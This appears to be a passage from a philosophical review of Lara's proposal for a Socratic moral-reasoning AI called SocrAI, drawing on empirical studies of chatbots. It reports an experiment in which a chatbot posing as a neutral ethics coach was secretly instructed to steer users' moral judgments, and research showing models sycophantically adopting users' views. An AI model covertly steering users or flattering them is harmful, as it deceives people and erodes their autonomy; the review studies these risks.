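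They then consider a harder case, from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. On one reading of the novel, Huck believes he ought to return his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to Jim's owner, and only sympathy stops him. If Huck were more consistent, he might dismiss his sympathy as a bias and turn Jim in. This is the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that better reasoning from bad premises can make things worse.

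Schaefer and Savulescu reply that the other items on their list would help Huck. Empathy would help him see what slavery would mean for Jim, and avoiding bias would undermine the racism behind his sense of duty. They add that people who resolve a contradiction at least stop holding a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Unless they systematically drop the wrong belief, they should become more reliable.

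The second reply is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose Huck is equally likely to drop his loyalty to Jim or his belief that he must return him. He then has an even chance of holding a consistent and correct view. But he did the right thing while he was inconsistent, and now he has an even chance of doing the wrong thing. So the defence depends mostly on empathy and avoidance of bias. Lara includes only a cognitive form of empathy, which Huck could have while still thinking it his duty to return Jim, and he does not list avoidance of bias. His answer to the sophist objection is therefore weaker than theirs.

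### Pluralism and equal consideration

Lara accepts pluralism, the view that several irreconcilable values or moral positions can each be acceptable. He rejects scepticism, which would leave no grounds for preferring any position to another. Both views allow for the same amount of disagreement between users, but a pluralist can still say that some users are wrong. For Lara, the rules of reasoning eliminate some positions but leave more than one that is acceptable. SocrAI should present as many of the acceptable positions as possible, because people find it easier to form their own judgment when they can compare alternatives.

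Lara thinks that anyone who sees autonomy as characteristic of morality has to accept pluralism, but this does not follow. A student can work out a proof for herself even when only one answer is correct, and a person might likewise reach the one true moral view by her own reflection. Pluralism is also not neutral. A devout Catholic or a convinced utilitarian may believe that there is one correct moral theory, and would then be using an assistant whose design assumes otherwise.

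In his discussion of empathy, Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal point of view that gives "equal consideration" to everyone's beliefs and interests. He treats this as a formal requirement of morality, much like consistency, but whether it is one depends on what he means by it.

On a weak reading, people must apply the same rules to everyone. The woman could meet this requirement while putting her father first, if she agreed that other people may put their own parents first. So could an egoist who thinks that everyone should look after themselves. On a strong reading, everyone's interests count equally in deciding what to do. That excludes the egoist and makes it harder for the woman to justify favouring her father, but it is a substantive moral view that many people reject. Lara's wording suggests the strong reading, which would give him a better answer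 to the sophist objection but would sacrifice the neutrality he wants. He also does not say who "everyone" includes, and a user who thinks that animals count will get different results from one who does not.

Lara would do better to claim only that SocrAI could be neutral among theories that accept some form of impartiality. SocrAI could tell users that it assumes this much, and it would still accommodate most of the disagreements they bring to it.

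### Several mentors instead of one neutral questioner

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to neutrality for a different reason. They agree with Lara that AI should improve people's judgment rather than replace it, and they like the idea of a Socratic partner. But they say that the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and that people learned from him partly because they had to contend with his beliefs.

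Volkman and Gabriels drew on the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who argued that a moral theory is inadequate if any clever adolescent can apply it without judging what is truly worthwhile. They thought the minimal perspective of Lara's assistant had this fault, and they doubted that AI would soon show more nuanced judgment than such an adolescent.

Lara describes a dilemma for any system that helps people decide. If it only makes users better informed and more consistent with the values they already have, it preserves pluralism but offers limited improvement. If it pushes a particular view, users who disagree must either obey or carry on as before. In reply to Klincewicz, Lara defends minimal standards such as consistency as a real help to people who are already on a reasonable path, but he thinks moral education can offer more.

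Their alternative is a set of AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition. A virtual Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher, might debate with a virtual Confucius, a virtual Socrates and the user. The transcript would resemble a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and final editor. They compare this to science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on colleagues to expose their mistakes. Developers could add mentors one at a time. As evidence that this was feasible, they cite a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its answers for his. They would judge users by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of their contributions, as teachers judge philosophy students.

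Lara could reply that Hursthouse's remark concerns theories of right action, and SocrAI does not apply one. He could also point out that Volkman and Gabriels's proposal still faces the problem of neutrality, because someone must choose which traditions to include, how many mentors each one gets and how well they argue. A Stoic mentor could win a debate with a Confucian one just by being more eloquent. Volkman and Gabriels say that the system as a whole would approach neutrality, "as appropriate to the role of an excellent librarian". A user who watches mentors debate may also do less thinking than one who has to propose and defend her own answer.

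Still, they are right that a summary of Stoicism is a poor substitute for an argument with a Stoic. The proposals could be combined. SocrAI could question the woman until she has a considered position, then let her test it against one mentor who thinks deceiving a patient is always wrong and another who puts a child's duty to protect her parents first. She would know that each mentor was arguing for a view, so she could resist their influence more easily than that of a questioner who only appears neutral.

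### Two tests of neutrality in language models

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a questioner of that kind in an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They gave 53 people in Hong Kong eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. Forty-seven of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

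For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. Its hidden instructions described it as an ethics coach "with neutral position", but told it to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, using questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was trying to move them. For the other four scenarios, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

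| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were statistically significant in both steered conditions but not in the control condition. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the steering. This inference is weak, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

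The study has a larger problem as a test of Socratic dialogue. The chatbot almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but a balanced discussion might have done the same by presenting people who held strong opinions with considerations on the other side. The control conversations cannot rule this out because they were not about the scenarios. The researchers checked whether ratings drifted towards the average by themselves and found no drift over the five minutes, but control ratings that began above 5 fell over the following two weeks. A comparison with a chatbot that questioned people without a hidden aim would have been more informative. Even so, the experiment shows how easily an operator can disguise persuasion as inquiry, since the questions need not look partisan.

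Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied influence in the other direction, from the user to the model. They asked eight language models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with a note attributing a different answer to the model itself, the user or another AI, and recorded how often the model came to prefer that answer to its original one.

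GPT-4o switched in 44% of cases when the note attributed the answer to the user and in 17% when it attributed the answer to another AI. The figures were 61% and 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 100% and 61% for Qwen-2.5. These models switched at least as often when the note presented the answer as their own earlier one. The other five models, most of them newer, were much less sensitive to the source. Even when the note presented the answer as their own, they adopted it in only 12% to 42% of cases.

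In a separate experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at different distances from the models' own. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions no more than two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. If a model's questions followed the same pattern, SocrAI would challenge users who roughly agreed with it less than it challenged other users. Wang and Koch did not test this, since they measured the models' own answers and used no live users.

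The models also showed strong preferences before anyone tried to influence them. GPT-5.4's preferred answer was at one end of the scale in 63% of the dilemmas. A model can ask fair questions without stating its preference, but that preference may still affect which facts it mentions and which of the user's claims it leaves unchallenged.

The two studies concern different failures. In Hong Kong, the researchers wrote the bias into the chatbot's instructions, so anyone who read the instructions would have found it. A company that offered SocrAI could publish the assistant's instructions and let outsiders check that it used them. In Wang and Koch's study, nobody told the models to favour the user or to take sides. These tendencies presumably came from training, so publishing the instructions would not reveal them, and developers would have to test for them. For example, they could have the assistant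 question pairs of users who start from opposite answers to the same dilemma, then ask judges who do not know its instructions whether it challenged both users equally hard.

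## The virtual assistant compared with a human Socratic teacher

In the title of his paper, Lara asks why anyone would want a virtual assistant when they could have a Socrates. To answer, he imagines the strongest human alternative he can, a teacher who knows philosophy and ethics, speaks well, can search the same databases as SocrAI and stays neutral about values. He compares the two on teaching skills, neutrality and ability to motivate. He concludes that SocrAI would be preferable, provided that its conversation improves, people can access it and its designers take certain precautions.

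### Teaching skills

Lara thinks SocrAI would handle information better than a human teacher. A teacher can look up the same studies, but a computer does it faster, never tires and can take more factors into account. When the woman in the invented case says that bad news shortens lives, SocrAI could search the medical literature while she is still talking. Lara also expects its sensors to detect sooner than a teacher would that someone is in no state to decide. This is less obvious, because a teacher who knew the woman might realise that hospitals frighten her, while a sensor might register only a racing heart.

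In 2021, human teachers were much better at dialogue than virtual assistants. Lara wrote that the assistants missed nuances and anything left unsaid, which made talking to them slow and sometimes useless. That is no longer true. GPT-5 mostly passed for a student in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, and *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people turning to chatbots for emotional support and daily conversation. But a good Socratic teacher needs more than fluency, including a sense of which questions to postpone.

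Lara expected SocrAI to be expensive at first and then to become cheaper, as mobile phones and computers had, perhaps with the help of public subsidies. It would then be easier to access than a teacher, who works fixed hours and speaks few languages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

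Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) describes the five they used as covering maths, science and games of skill, so we can infer little from them about the price of a good conversation about a dying father. But prices have fallen so steeply that the cost of the language model is unlikely to deter many people. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced ones, so someone who did not want to tell a company about her family could run an assistant at home. The sensors and the virtual reality headset would cost extra.

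Lara concluded that SocrAI would have better teaching skills than a human Socratic teacher once it could hold a proper conversation and people could afford it. Both conditions are now largely met.

### Neutrality without a body or feelings

Lara also thinks that the assistant, if nobody manipulates it, would be more neutral than a human teacher because it lacks the biased emotions and attitudes that evolution gave human beings. The strong moral preferences that Wang and Koch found in language models weaken this claim, since a model that learns from human writing can pick up human biases without having any feelings. Human teachers are biased too, but their biases differ, so pupils of different teachers may discover them by comparing what they learned. Pupils who all use the same model would be less likely to discover its biases this way.

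Lara worries more about the emotions a machine might arouse in its user, and he proposes three precautions. Designers should restrict SocrAI to training intellectual abilities. They should not give it a recognisable human or animal form, because owners of companion robots have become attached to them and credited them with mental states or social status. They should also avoid "affective computing", by which he means techniques for imitating the user's emotions and attitudes.

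Lara anticipates the objection that people would find such a cold assistant unpleasant. He replies that they got used to telephones and online shops, which also replaced human contact with a machine. Neither comparison is close, because a telephone has a person at the other end and shopping online does not involve being told that your beliefs contradict each other. He argues more convincingly that people who are shy, irritable or violent may find a machine easier to deal with than a teacher.

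The ban on a human or animal form made sense when the main evidence came from robots. Since then, people have become attached to chatbots that have no body. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* traces the tendency to see chatbots as human to their language, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a narrative review, lists fluency, simulated empathy and personalization among the features that may increase trust and the sense of a social presence. This is awkward for Lara because, although SocrAI can do without simulated empathy, it has to talk fluently to match a teacher and remember what a user said earlier to catch her in a contradiction.

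*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a survey of 666 users of AI companions in China. Users who saw their companion as more human tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, though the survey cannot show which came first.

In a controlled trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They then scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5 by asking participants how much they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt without it.

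Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, both voice groups were less dependent than the text group, with regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. If Lara were right about what causes attachment, the order would have been reversed, with the text group least dependent and the engaging-voice group most dependent. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own (−0.06). That is mildly encouraging for SocrAI, since its conversations would often be personal.

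These differences are small, and they do not show that text makes people dependent. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 for those given text, so a comparison at equal use may compare different kinds of people. The researchers also gave the two voices special instructions, which changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. Most participants were hardly dependent at all, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week. Still, the trial does not support the idea that users stay more detached from a plainer machine.

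People who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be more dependent on it, though this may be because dependent people talk to it more. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users. If long use causes dependence, SocrAI's constant availability, which Lara counts in its favour, is also a risk, and a teacher's limited hours protect the pupil. Designers might do more good by limiting the length of sessions than by making the assistant colder.

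*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to testing Lara's ban on imitated emotion. The researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it sought or avoided a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned people to different versions and followed them over 20 sessions. The effects depended on how strongly the model had been altered and how much people used it. A similar trial with a Socratic assistant could test whether a cold manner protects users or only makes them lose interest.

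### Motivation

Neither the assistant nor the human teacher looks likely to motivate people, because both train reasoning rather than desires. Lara relies on what he calls "the persuasive power of reason", by which a convincing argument can arouse desires and emotions. He also thinks people are moved more by arguments they have worked out for themselves, and still more by those they have had to defend against an expert. If the woman concludes after an hour of questions that her father should choose how much to hear, she may be readier to speak to him than if a friend had told her to.

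That is probably true of many people, though Lara only assumes it is plausible and offers no evidence. It does less for someone who knows what she ought to do but keeps putting it off. Lara's own account of autonomy requires resolve and self-control, and it is not clear how questions about her reasoning would strengthen either. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades says that Socrates is the only man who has ever made him feel ashamed, but admits that he goes back to courting the crowd as soon as he leaves. So even Socrates, who could at least make people ashamed of themselves, had this problem.

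A human teacher would benefit from the power of reason just as much, so Lara needs another way to distinguish the assistant from the teacher. He suggests virtual reality, which could make other people's situations more vivid, but relies mainly on trust. He expects people to find a machine's observations more reliable than a teacher's, since they widely believe that machines lack many human weaknesses of thought and will. He also thinks they would find SocrAI more predictable than a teacher, who can always respond unexpectedly. The argument from predictability suited the assistants of 2021 better than today's language models, which can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

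### Two changes of mind about trust

Lara and Deckers had already argued that people would trust a machine more than a human partner in dialogue, and they wanted designers to increase that trust. They suggested, among other things, matching the assistant's personality to the user's. People are drawn to others with similar traits, so users would place more trust in an assistant that spoke in a way that suited their character and mood.

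A year later, Lara accepts the same psychological claim but draws the opposite conclusion. If users warm to a machine that resembles them, they may depend on it too much, and a malicious designer could manipulate them more easily. The change fits his emphasis on autonomy, because resembling the user doesn't affect the quality of the assistant's questions.

The other suggestion was to publish up-to-date statistics on the assistant's past success. In 2021 Lara drops this and proposes instead that users be able to pause the conversation and ask where a piece of information comes from and what authority the source has. He does not explain the change, but there is a good reason for it. A diagnostic program can be judged by whether patients turn out to have the diseases it named, but it is hard to say what a success rate would measure for a neutral assistant, which has no list of correct moral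 answers to check its users' conclusions against.

A source is also more useful than a success rate to someone who wants to think for herself, because she can use it to check a specific claim instead of trusting the machine in general. If SocrAI casts doubt on the woman's belief that bad news shortens lives, she can ask which study it is relying on and read it. But this safeguard works only if people use it, and *Rage against the authority machines* mentions users who filed legal briefs written by language models without checking them. A good teacher would send the pupil to the source, and SocrAI should probably do the same without being asked.

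### Trust and deference

Lara's reliance on trust is in tension with his case against ethical advisors. He rejected them partly because people who believe that a computer is reliable tend to defer to it, but he relies on the same belief to make SocrAI more motivating than a teacher. He would presumably reply that SocrAI makes no recommendations for its users to defer to.

*Rage against the authority machines* gives this defence a better foundation by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. In its example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She finds out either way, but she has to take his word for it only if he tells her. The paper calls the first way deference and the second inspiration. It argues that moral assistants should be "inspiration machines", because someone who accepts that an act is wrong without understanding why will not know what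 to do in a new situation.

An inspiration machine still needs some trust. If Sonja's colleague jokes every time they meet that she has botched her statistics, she has no reason to check. If a colleague with extensive training in statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, she has reason to check, but she will still find any mistake by looking at her own work. The assistant needs what the paper calls legitimacy, meaning that users think its questions deserve an answer without treating it as a moral authority.

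This removes most of the conflict in Lara's position, because trust that gets people to start thinking is different from trust that lets them stop. But beyond legitimacy, Lara wants people to find arguments more persuasive because they come from a dialogue with a machine that seems more reliable than a human. If the woman has seen for herself why her argument fails, the machine's reliability should add nothing to her conviction, and if it does, she is partly deferring to the machine.

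An assistant can also give orders by asking questions. *Rage against the authority machines* gives the example "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The "Are you aware" questions by Lara and Deckers carry the same risk, since a user may accept the verdict they contain. *Rage against the authority machines* still quotes these questions with approval, as a way of sparking curiosity.

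Conversely, the paper allows that a flat statement can inspire. An assistant might assert that eating steak is right because it will bring the most pleasure, and a user who treats this as a claim to argue with could learn something about her own reasons. People's attitude to the assistant therefore matters most, and a rule against recommendations only partly controls it. A user who trusts SocrAI to find flaws may also assume that her view is sound when it stops asking questions. SocrAI could tell her that it has only run out of questions, but she might not believe it.

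The trial by Fang and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers had registered their questions about voice and topic in advance, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but this result came from an exploratory analysis. It also concerns emotional dependence, and people can defer to a machine without depending on it emotionally. But a designer who sets out to maximise trust, as Lara and Deckers did, should check for both emotional dependence and deference.

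### How a Socratic persona scored

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared a Socratic assistant with three alternatives by instructing five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to play each role. The Socratic persona asked probing questions and refused to give direct answers. A "guardian angel" offered comfort, a "rational counselor" analysed costs and principles, and a "virtue exemplar" combined all three approaches.

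Each model played each role in six situations. In one, a pregnant woman has learned that her fetus has Down syndrome and disagrees with her husband about whether to end the pregnancy. The researchers scripted three turns in which the user asks for help, expresses resistance, and then asks directly what the assistant would choose and why. Coders rated the 360 resulting responses from 1 to 7 on support for autonomy, guidance for thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and relationship building.

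| Persona | Average rating | Unevenness across the six qualities | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |
| Rational counselor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |

Wu and colleagues rank the virtue exemplar best overall, but the Socratic persona had the highest average. It fell to third place because the final score amounts to the average minus the standard deviation across the six qualities. The Socratic persona did best on autonomy, guidance and neutrality, but lacked emotional attunement. Lara would hardly consider that a flaw, since he wants SocrAI to keep its distance, so by his standards the formula lowers the persona's score for behaving as it should.

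The ratings are still weak evidence for Lara's case. The researchers had told the Socratic persona to behave in the ways that earned top marks for guidance and neutrality, so its high scores partly reflect how well it followed instructions. The second coder rated only about a fifth of the conversations, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone. Agreement between the two was lowest for the Socratic persona (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the user was scripted, the study also could not show whether anyone's reasoning improved.

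Wu and colleagues say an assistant must stop its Socratic questioning at once when it detects signs of danger, such as talk of suicide, and direct the user to help. Lara should adopt this recommendation, which his precautions do not include. SocrAI would need it as an explicit rule, though a sensible teacher would do the same without one.

Lara's claim that SocrAI would do better than a human Socrates is still a prediction. He cites no study that compares a Socratic AI with a human teacher of ethics, and Wu, Jin, Teng and their colleagues did not make that comparison either. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had mixed results, with maths gains in Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind), small gains in Tennessee middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low) and lower grades at a US university (Liu and colleagues), but none tested moral reasoning.
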